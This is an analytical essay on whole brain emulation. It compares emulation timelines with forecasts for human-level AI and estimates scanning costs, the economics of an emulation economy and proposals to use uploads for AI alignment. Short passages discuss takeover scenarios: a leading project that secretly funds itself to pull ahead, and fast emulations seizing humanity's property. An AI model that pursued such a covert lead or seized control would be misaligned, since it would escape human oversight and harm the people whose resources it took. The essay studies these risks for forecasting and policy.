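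Language models did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from RAND, an American policy institute. People directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. AI companies have released stronger models since. Drafting a report under supervision doesn't make a system as capable as a person in general, but no emulation can do anything comparable, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

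Emulation researchers have noticed that human-level AI may arrive first. The programme in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) includes a talk by David Dalrymple, the davidad of the uploading plan, called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". The title of Sandberg's talk ended with "Too Little, Too Late?"

### Learning from the brain on the way

Even if ordinary AI research had stalled, emulation research might still have led to human-level AI before it led to an emulation. If neuroscientists discovered the rule by which synapses in the cortex change during learning, and it worked much better than existing AI methods, developers could try it in an artificial network within weeks. Emulation builders would still have to scan a brain, model its other cell types and chemicals, and give the emulation a body. Brain-inspired AI needs only the useful parts of this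 research, so it would probably come first.

Some critics conclude that emulation research does more harm than good. They expect human-level AI that isn't copied from a person to be extremely dangerous, and they think a complete emulation might help prevent a disaster because it would have human values. But before research produces a complete emulation, it will produce many partial results, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or brain region. If AI developers can use those results, the research brings the danger closer until it produces a complete emulation, which most projects never do.

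The critics also reject the obvious ways around this problem. A secret project would have to be very large and run for many years, and people would leave and take ideas with them. A project could try to copy the brain without learning any general principles, but its builders would still have to test small models and fill gaps in their data. The easiest way to fill a gap is to train the model until it works, and it is easier to find a rule that works than the one human brains use, so the result could be capable without being very human. A frozen emulation wouldn't reveal the learning rules, but the critics think it would only be about as useful as the language models we already have.

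So far, neuroscience has contributed little to modern AI. An appendix to the memo sorts 20 major advances by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot: the idea of the neural network itself, and convolutional networks, which are good at recognising images. Five had a weak connection and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On the memo's central estimate, neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress, and $100 million for emulation would equal about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The money would therefore bring human-level AI closer by

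0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

The critics can fairly reply that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience because neuroscientists haven't yet understood much of what is worth borrowing. The memo's calculation is a reasonable guide to the next $100 million, but a poor one to a project that is close to success and whose researchers know how human synapses learn.

A narrower defence covers only wiring maps. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that faster progress on such maps would make the arrival of superhuman AI safer. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) One reason to treat maps differently is that they show which neurons connect but not the rules that made them connect that way, so an AI developer who had the map would still have to discover the learning rules. Even a critic of emulation research may find this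 argument somewhat persuasive.

The argument that a brain map wouldn't give AI developers the brain's learning rules is a better defence of mapping than of emulation, because the map wouldn't give those rules to emulation builders either. Emulation builders also want maps with molecular labels, which might reveal more about how synapses change.

### When emulations might arrive

The most widely quoted date for the first emulation is 2064. People sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from a later computer simulation by one of the roadmap's authors, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

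T = max(T_computers, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

If computers were fast enough by 2045, scanning worked by 2040 and neuroscientists could interpret the scans by 2060, the first emulation would arrive in 2060.

To estimate when computers would be ready, Sandberg chose a level of detail at random, usually close to level 5 of the roadmap's scale, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He then projected future computing improvements from past ones, assuming an eventual slowdown. For scanning, he assumed that a serious effort would begin within the next 30 years and take about a decade. He gave neuroscience the widest range because he saw no good way to estimate it. He also ran the model with a different set of historical computing data.

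| Result | Main data | Alternative data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent chance by | 2053 | 2047 |
| 50 per cent chance by | 2064 | 2059 |
| 75 per cent chance by | 2080 | 2074 |
| Futures in which computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |

The dates exclude cases where emulation never arrives. If we include them, the main version gives about a 40 per cent chance of emulation by 2064, and the alternative gives about a 25 per cent chance by 2059.

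Sandberg says that his model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should treat its predictions with great caution. He counted only processing speed because he expected computers to have enough memory many years before they were fast enough, but memory is the tighter limit on today's chips. The model also sets no limit on the cost of scanning.

The model's more lasting lesson is that how much warning people get depends on which requirement arrives last. Computers were last in 56 per cent of the model's futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If computers come last, people will see emulations of larger and larger animals for years before the first human emulation. If neuroscience comes last, the field might seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies.

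Schons offers a newer forecast, based on the costs of current methods and on discussions with more than 50 researchers.

| Brain | When | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva or fruit fly | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s, or up to ten years later | $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars |

He calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic and says that either project could easily cost ten times more. Both also depend on success with a small animal first.

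The first row is the best supported. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their longer report, reports that neuroscientists already collect enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, but it gives no date for when such emulations will arrive. In one project, researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva as it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Such data could show how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour, which researchers will need to know to emulate larger brains.

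Schons expects the first human emulation, in the last row, to combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human brain without any particular person's memories or character. He expects copies of individuals to come later but doesn't say when.

These estimates can change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full wiring map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks a map could be made in about five years for $100 million. He credits three advances: expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method; protein labels that give each neuron its own colour; and PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. His figure is a projection, and elsewhere in his essay he estimates that a first mouse map would cost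 in the low hundreds of millions.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Forecasts for AI vary even more. Sarma and colleagues define human-level AI roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. As of early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, mostly pointed to the 2030s. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines actually replacing all human labour.

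None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. Company leaders benefit from sounding close to success. The survey's answers date from 2023, before much of the recent progress, and the date they predicted had already become 13 years sooner in a single year. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, since it has never arrived. But several kinds of forecasts now predict earlier dates than they used to, which is some evidence that AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected.

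The memo's writer thinks the dates for AI and for emulation barely overlap, and that everyone who has considered the matter agrees. Both claims are too strong. Hanson has considered it at length and disagreed, and the survey's date for AI, 2047, is about when Schons hopes for a human emulation. Anyone who accepts the survey's date should allow some chance that emulations come first.

Emulations have only a small chance of arriving first, though, because AI would have to arrive on the slow side of current forecasts and emulation on the fast side. The two dates are also linked. Anything that helps AI do scientific research will also help it trace neurons and design experiments, so emulation is unlikely to speed up greatly unless AI also improves.

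### 190,000 years at the microscope

Scanning is the part of the work that better software can help with least. Tracing neurons requires images with a resolution of about 10 nanometres in each direction. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, which at that resolution makes 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A fast electron microscope records up to 200 million voxels a second, so one microscope would need

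5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 80 years. Twenty microscopes could do the job in four. The memo describes this scan as if it had happened, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the largest piece mapped in such detail is one cubic millimetre. The Wellcome Trust's projection was similar, at 20 microscopes for about five years.

A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or more than 9,000 years with the same 20 microscopes. Buying enough microscopes to finish within a few years would cost around $100 billion, which is also Schons's rough figure for a first human map at current costs.

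Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper, but only with faster optics. In the most advanced demonstration of the kind needed, a microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as long as with electron microscopes. A newer type of light microscope records voxels 56 times faster. If it kept that speed on such finely prepared tissue, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

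No one has yet combined the two, and the faster microscope's resolution is too low to trace every neuron. If the combination works, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $2.8–4 billion. Technicians would also have to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks, then swell and stain them. Each block needs about an hour and a half of handling, so this would keep roughly 1,000 people busy for the year.

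Recording more kinds of molecule would multiply the work. A single pass can show four to six proteins, so showing 20 would take about four passes, or 64,000 microscope-years. Schons worries that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, which is beyond what repeated staining can do today.

Software matters more once the images exist. Experts who corrected the traced neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each one. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving applied to the whole brain, almost 4 billion hours would remain, or a year's work for nearly two million people. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on almost complete automation, which many researchers expect fairly soon.

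### If human-level AI comes first

AI that could do the work of neuroscientists and engineers would remove many of these delays, but growing neurons and scanning with microscopes would still take time. The memo breaks the remaining work into three steps that mostly have to be done in order.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Working out the rules by which neurons respond and learn | 3–12 |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 |
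| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's writer thinks six months might be possible if everything worked the first time, but considers more than a year realistic. The memo's opening summary gives a more cautious estimate of several years.

The time estimate for the first step depends on how long each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes to mature, which is one to three months. Researchers need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them, and they will need three or four if simulations can't replace most of the experiments. Some synaptic changes also take weeks, so experiments on them would have to run for weeks after the neurons had matured, and twelve months could easily be too short. The measurements would cost about $100 million if a million are enough, but $5–10 billion if a hundred million are needed.

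The mouse test looks too short as well. Two to four months is enough to find out whether an emulated mouse can run a maze and remember it the next day, but small errors in the update rules could take years to show. A careful team would probably want to test monkeys too before it destroyed a human brain, and the memo's timetable leaves no time for that.

Finishing the human scan in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as finishing in a year. Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant types each year. The memo assumes that factories could build the rest during the first two steps, but only if somebody ordered tens of thousands of microscopes before the mouse tests had shown which molecules the scan must record. If the tests showed that the design was wrong, the team would have to modify the microscopes or start again.

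Very capable AI might find shortcuts to emulation. Simulating the molecules in a synapse now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as growing and testing a real neuron, but better algorithms could make simulation cheaper and remove most of the wait for cells to mature. A new scanning method would help even more. X-rays can already image brain tissue in fine detail without slicing it, but only in pieces tens of micrometres across, and scanning a human brain at present speeds would take millions of years. The memo's writer doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better method, because any scanner has to read petabytes of detail from deep inside more than a litre of tissue.

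The timetable also assumes that thinking takes almost no time, which would require AI well beyond the human level. AI only as good as today's best scientists would still run failed experiments and follow wrong theories. Schons is sceptical because emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on each other, so greatly speeding up a few may not speed up the whole much. A year therefore looks close to the minimum, and several years seems more likely. The AI doing the research would presumably keep improving during that time.

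### What could reverse the order

A long halt in AI development could let emulations arrive first. If governments stopped AI at its present level, researchers would have to finish emulation with today's tools. Even on Schons's optimistic dates, the halt would have to last more than 20 years.

It's easy to underestimate how stable such a halt would need to be. Suppose it has the same chance h of collapsing in any given month. The chance that it lasts T months is then

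e^(−hT).

A halt would have an even chance of lasting 25 years only if its collapse rate were low enough for it to last 36 years on average. Few international agreements restricting a profitable technology have to last that long before achieving their purpose.

A later halt could be much shorter, perhaps only a year or two, if governments let AI advance until it could run the emulation research and then stopped it from becoming more capable. Human-level AI would still come first, but emulations could arrive before AI that far surpassed people. But a halt with an average length of 12 months would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting the 12 months that the memo allows for building an emulation.

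The other possibility is far greater funding. A billion dollars would be at least ten times what the world now spends on emulation in a year. But fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and training more takes years. The memo estimates that if human-level AI comes first anyway, a billion dollars spent beforehand would bring emulation forward by only about half a month, because the AI would quickly redo or replace most of the work.

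Funding on the scale of AI's might change the dates more. Schons's figure of tens of billions for a human emulation is less than AI companies and their investors spend in a year. That much money could buy tens of thousands of microscopes and pay for many teams to try different methods at once. But it couldn't make neurons mature sooner, and researchers would still have to find out which molecules matter. If the research revealed how brains learn, AI developers could use the discovery long before anyone had finished scanning a human brain.

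## How much would emulations matter beside designed AI?

If emulations arrived first and were cheap to run, they could transform the economy. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson guesses that emulations will be the next change as big as the arrival of humans, farming or industry. If capable AI arrived first, employers would already have skilled AI workers they could copy, and emulations would matter only where someone specifically needed a human mind.

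### Wages near running cost

High pay for engineers doesn't quickly produce more engineers today, because people take decades to grow up and train. An employer could copy an emulated engineer in the time it takes to load a file. Suppose, for illustration, that she costs $5 an hour to run and can earn $50. Anyone with spare computers would run more copies of her, pushing the wage down until it was close to $5. An emulation without savings would then earn just enough to pay for its own hardware, power and cooling, and a human couldn't live on the same wage.

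Emulations would also compete fiercely with each other. In a post from the same 2008 debate as Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman explains that they would have to rent their hardware and would lose it if they couldn't pay. If one lawyer's copies can afford $5.10 an hour for a machine and another's can afford only $5, the first lawyer's copies will end up with nearly all the machines. A small difference in skill could therefore give one person's copies almost all the work in a profession. This helps explain why Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to make up most of the workforce.

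Training would have the same effect. An emulation on subsistence pay can't stop work for thousands of hours to study, so an investor would pay for one copy to learn a skill such as a new programming language. The investor would then duplicate her and collect repayment from the duplicates' wages. Her untrained colleagues would lose their machines.

Hanson hopes that humans would live on their investments, as retired people do now, because they would own all the land and shares when the new economy began. A $1,000 investment that grew as fast as an economy doubling every month would be worth about $4 million after a year. Someone with no savings would depend on charity or welfare.

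### Could an economy double every month?

In a common textbook model, output is proportional to

K^0.3 × L^0.7,

where K is the amount of equipment and L the amount of labour. If equipment doubles and labour stays the same, output rises by only 23 per cent. If both double, output doubles. Emulations turn computers into workers, so factories could make both. But an economy that doubles every month still has to build, each month, as much equipment as it already has.

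In a critical review of *The Age of Em*, published on Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan reports Hanson's two arguments that an emulation economy could double within weeks. The first is that 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew much faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

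Caplan finds both arguments very weak. Even a zoning law could delay a factory, key natural resources could run short, and any essential task that emulations did badly would have to wait for humans. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate.

The bottleneck argument is strong, because the slowest essential product sets the pace. If printers could double in number every week but power stations took a year to build, the printers would soon have no electricity. Even the AI chip industry, which attracts enormous investment, grows much more slowly than Hanson's economy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This small part of the economy would therefore double every nine or ten months. Emulated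 engineers might speed this up, but to match Hanson's economy they would have to make growth about ten times faster, and do the same in every industry that chip factories depend on.

Caplan's own guess seems too low, though. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, and at twice that rate it would double roughly every 12 years. If employers could copy skilled workers freely for a few dollars an hour, most desk jobs would no longer be short of labour, and the growth rate could easily more than double. Even an economy that doubled every year or two would be growing extraordinarily fast.

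### Docile workers and nervous owners

Hanson often argues that because people behave a certain way, copies of people will too. Caplan objects that employers would choose to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Most of what Hanson says about emulated society would then be wrong.

A commenter on the review goes further and suggests that builders would remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson answers that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while leaving the rest working. This is a good reply about the first emulations, whose builders would understand little of what they had copied. It doesn't answer Caplan, because an employer can choose docile people without understanding their brains.

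The two economists also disagree about how employers would treat emulations. Hanson thinks employers would seldom use pain, because modern employers hardly ever do, which suggests that pain doesn't motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Whether life as an emulation would be tolerable might therefore depend on whether emulations had the right to leave.

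Caplan also doubts that humans could keep their wealth. Many generations of fast emulations would pass in one human year. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, he puts the chance of losing it at about 40 per cent per human year. That figure requires about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, a year has only 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

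This is still a frightening risk, but the 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and Hanson has a reason to think the true one is lower. Retired emulations would rely on the same laws and banks as humans, so working emulations that stole from humans would threaten their own retirement. Caplan himself is fairly relaxed, because he thinks emulations chosen for docility would pose no serious threat.

### Could the first project pull far ahead?

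These forecasts assume that many owners compete. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson describes how he expects this competition to arise. Companies would first build the most accurate emulation they could afford. Few investors tolerate ten years of losses, so most projects would fail, and later teams would learn from them what not to try. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would attract huge investment in its rivals. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the leader to be little more than a year ahead.

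The leader would then cut costs and start selling once an emulation cost much less than the workers it replaced. Regulators and customers might need months or years to accept the product. Hanson thinks the winning company could make trillions of dollars, and that its country might become as dominant as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But knowledge would leak to competitors, so nobody would take over the world.

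Shulman replied that the leader could pull far ahead by having millions of copies of its best engineers work on making emulation cheaper. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* he adds that a company could pay for this secretly by selling music, games and books online without revealing who made them. He thinks it more likely that a government would seize the project and give it a large share of the country's computers.

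Shulman also thinks such a workforce could be unusually united. A government could scan people it trusted, test copies of them exhaustively, and regularly restore the workers from saved states to keep their values from drifting. Hanson doubted this, pointing out that twins fight and political movements split into factions. He expected companies to choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, not for extreme loyalty.

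Hanson and Yudkowsky's economic disagreement was about whether the leader's research would be cheaper. Hanson argued that it wouldn't, because a company that uses an emulation for research gives up the income from renting it out. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers wholesale while everyone else paid retail. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed.

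Hanson's argument works once rivals can rent the same emulated researchers as the first project. Until then, they can use borrowed money only to hire human engineers. The size of the first project's lead therefore depends partly on how long it keeps its emulations to itself.

The lead also depends on hardware. Shulman assumed that emulations would cost less than highly paid people, so a national government could run millions of them at once. On the memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100s per emulation, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run only 5,000. Running a million on those chips would require cutting the number each emulation needs 200-fold, to 100. At $2 per chip per hour, each would then cost $200 an hour, about the same as a skilled human worker. Human engineers would therefore have to achieve most of that reduction themselves, and rivals could catch up in the meantime.

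Speed matters as well. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a researcher who studies for a hundred years in eight hours and then splits into a million copies. That researcher would have to run at about 110,000 times human speed. According to the memo, five times human speed is possible, and at that speed a hundred years of study would take twenty years.

Governments might start racing long before emulations were useful. In the same debate, Miller suggested that a rich group would build the first one for prestige, even if the emulation thought at a tenth of human speed and lost the group a fortune. A thousand hours on 20,000 rented chips would cost about $40 million, far less than the scan. Everyone would then expect emulations to become cheap eventually, and Miller feared that the United States and China would each take dangerous risks to get them first, even if both would prefer to go slowly.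 Hanson objected that people create such races by assuming they are in one.

### If capable AI is already for sale

In the more likely case, capable AI comes first, and the first emulations compete with both AI and people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares their costs. An emulation costs $40,000 an hour and runs at one to five times human speed, so it does the equivalent of an hour of human work for $8,000 to $40,000. A skilled human worker costs about $200 an hour.

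The cost difference is even larger with AI. A leading AI model could write a 2,000-word document, or about 3,000 tokens, for 3 to 9 cents at the memo's prices. An emulation might need three hours to write it, at a cost of $120,000. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy uses 8 to 16 chips.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if engineers made emulations a thousand times cheaper, as Hanson thinks they might, and nothing else changed.

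| Comparison | Emulation now | Alternative | Emulation after a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of skilled work | $8,000–40,000 | $200 (human) | $8–40 |
| A 2,000-word document | $120,000 | $0.03–0.09 (AI) | $120 |
| Minds running on 20,000 chips | 1 | 1,250–2,500 (AI) | 1,000 |

The comparison with human wages makes emulations look cheaper than they are, because a person's wage also covers the hours when they aren't working, while an emulation's owner must rent the computer even while the emulation sleeps. If it worked for eight hours in every 24 of its own time, each working hour would cost three times as much, or $24,000 to $120,000. Restoring a rested copy instead of letting a tired one sleep would avoid most of this expense, at least for jobs that didn't need memories of the previous day.

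The document comparison favors the AI because it counts only the words the AI delivers. An AI system that reads sources and reasons before it writes may produce far more text than the customer sees. But even if it produced a hundred times as much, the cost would be $3 to $9, and the emulation would still be more than 10,000 times as expensive. The comparison also ignores any difference in quality between the two documents.

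Counting minds per chip is also misleading because one copy of an AI model can usually serve many customers at once and write faster than any person. 1,250 copies could therefore do much more work than 1,250 people. But AI models may get bigger. If a future model needed 100 chips, the same hardware would run only 200 copies. With a thousandfold saving, an emulation would then need less hardware than a copy of the AI.

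Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with people, but they would make AI cheaper too, so emulations would gain no ground on AI. Only better emulation software could close the cost gap between them. The memo predicts that AI would stay ahead even then, because much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A compressed copy that faithfully reproduced a person would keep this inefficiency, while AI designers are free to avoid it.

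This argument is convincing for ordinary jobs. A 40-fold to 200-fold saving would make emulations cost about as much as human workers, and some compression methods might achieve that. But nobody would hire an emulated accountant for $200 an hour if AI could do the same accounts for a few cents.

Emulations would then matter only for work that requires a human mind. The memo lists four ways an emulation could be special: it is a particular person, it has human values, its abilities have known limits, and people might trust it for social or political reasons. The writer dismisses the last two because engineers can build limits into AI more easily, and living people with AI tools could sit on an oversight board at far lower cost. The first two have inspired more serious proposals.

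### Running trusted people faster

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If AI is advancing faster than their work, the obvious remedies are to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents a third option, davidad's proposal to upload the researchers and run them faster. He thinks unlimited funding might produce human uploads before 2040. The plan resembles OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment researcher, but people might have more reason to trust a mind that began as a known human than one that began as a language model.

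The memo's writer objects that emulation would bring a small speed-up at an enormous price. One emulation running at five times human speed would cost $350 million a year. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run 50 of them, for $17.5 billion a year, and together they would do as much thinking as 250 people who never slept. Scanning would also kill the volunteers, and a small error in the brain's update rules might leave a copy effectively drunk or insane.

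The best reply on cost is that hiring more people can't always replace giving one person more time. If a proof has twenty steps and each depends on the one before, five mathematicians may not finish it five times as fast as one. $350 million could be a reasonable price for solving such a problem if the alternative was a catastrophe. But a fivefold speed-up helps only if the copy is ready in time, and AI could advance a long way while engineers were still testing mice.

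The argument about trust is harder to settle. The writer thinks AI may be more trustworthy than an emulation, because developers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have worked much harder on testing it. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that smart people who seemed nice at first could all slowly go insane in the same way. A person who behaves well among colleagues and friends may not behave well as fifty copies in a data centre.

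Davidad's supporters could answer that uploads are insurance. Nobody will need them if testing shows that AI is trustworthy, but a mind of a familiar kind could be valuable if testing fails to settle the question. But building an emulation soon after human-level AI arrives would mean letting AI interpret the scans and work out the update rules. People who didn't trust the AI would have little reason to trust an emulation it had built.

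### Starting from a person

A more ambitious plan is to make an emulation progressively more intelligent until it can deal with dangerous AI itself. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a complete emulation could be very helpful in this way. This plan is appealing because the emulation would start with human values, so nobody would have to define them in code.

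The memo's writer has two objections. First, AI would already be more capable than the emulation and easier to improve, so the emulation could catch up only if everyone stopped improving AI. Second, a common medicine can change someone's personality, and making a person far more intelligent is a much bigger change. The writer suspects that engineers would find the effects of that change harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI system they had designed.

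Enhancing a mind slowly would help with the second objection. An enhanced mind needs a lot of subjective time to show what it can do on hard problems, and unedited copies of the same person, running at the same speed, could use that time to watch for changes in its character. But after enough improvements, the copies might no longer understand the arguments of the mind they were supposed to judge. Slow, careful enhancement also makes the first objection stronger.

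Yudkowsky's contribution to *Emulations Go Foom* suggests that enhancement might become possible sooner than Hanson expects. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand it well enough to upgrade it. Hanson replied that the savings would mostly come from removing unnecessary detail from the first model. Hanson is right about savings such as skipping inactive synapses, but replacing whole circuits with simpler ones would require the kind of understanding Yudkowsky had in mind.

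### Asking a copy what people value

An emulation could also serve as a record of human values. AI developers could ask it which outcomes it would accept and study how it reached its answers. It might even help show what people would conclude after more reflection than any living person has time for.

According to the memo, there are cheaper ways to learn about human values. Language models have learned a great deal about human morality from human writing, and researchers can interview living people. Making an emulation would kill the volunteer and record only one person's values, so a fair sample would require many volunteers to die. Long reflection would be the hardest behaviour to reproduce, speed up and check. Fifty years of it at five times human speed would take ten years and cost about $3.5 billion, and errors in the update rules could change the emulation's values.

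A copy could still provide one kind of evidence that interviews can't. Researchers might want to know whether someone's view of a moral question depends on which argument she hears first. A living person can hear the arguments for the first time only once, but researchers could restore an emulation to the same saved state and present them in a different order. If the answer changed, they would know that her first answer hadn't been a settled value.

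This would be an excellent experiment in moral psychology and might need only a few hours of running time. But it seems unlikely to determine whether AI turns out well, because AI developers could learn most of what they need from large surveys.

### If governments halt AI

A halt on AI development would remove or weaken several of these objections. Emulations would have time to arrive, and AI wouldn't keep improving while engineers tested them. If the halt left AI unable to do the most difficult research, emulations might be the only way to do more of that research quickly. People would also have a reason to fund emulations, since governments would presumably agree to a halt only if they thought AI was very dangerous.

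The halt would also change the argument that emulation research helps AI developers. While it lasted, developers couldn't legally use what neuroscientists had learned about the brain. But that knowledge would make breaking the agreement more tempting, and developers could use all of it when the halt ended.

The writer of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* agrees that a halt is the best case for emulations, and uses it to estimate what $100 million spent on emulation before human-level AI would achieve. The money is assumed to bring emulations forward by Δ = 0.3 months. That makes a difference only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those 0.3 months, just before the emulations were ready. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulations take T months to build, the probability of this is about

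hΔe^(−hT).

The value is highest when h = 1/T, which is when the average halt lasts as long as the emulations take. With T = 12 months, the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. The timing probably won't be ideal, so the writer uses 0.3 per cent.

The other inputs are guesses. The writer gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle for making AI safer, and a 10 per cent chance that world politics would then allow a halt. If both are true, having emulations in time is supposed to reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The benefit of the $100 million is then

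0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points,

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The writer thinks this probably isn't good value, but that a first $10 million, which scores 1.5, might be.

The two 10 per cent guesses have a large effect on the answer, because the calculation multiplies them.

| Chance that emulations would be useful | Chance of a halt in that case | Basis points per billion dollars |
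|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7 |

Someone who puts both chances at 30 per cent should consider $100 million a better investment than the $10 million the writer thinks may be worthwhile. The memo contains no evidence that rules out 30 per cent or supports 10 per cent over 3. The case against spending $1 billion is stronger. That investment scores 0.05 on the original guesses and only 0.45 with both chances at 30 per cent, because the writer expects it to save just half a month.

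These scores measure the value of getting emulations slightly sooner, which is much smaller than the value of having them at all. If emulations always arrived before a halt collapsed, the writer's guesses would imply a reduction in existential risk of 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.1 percentage points. If both chances were 30 per cent instead of 10, the reduction would be 0.9 percentage points.
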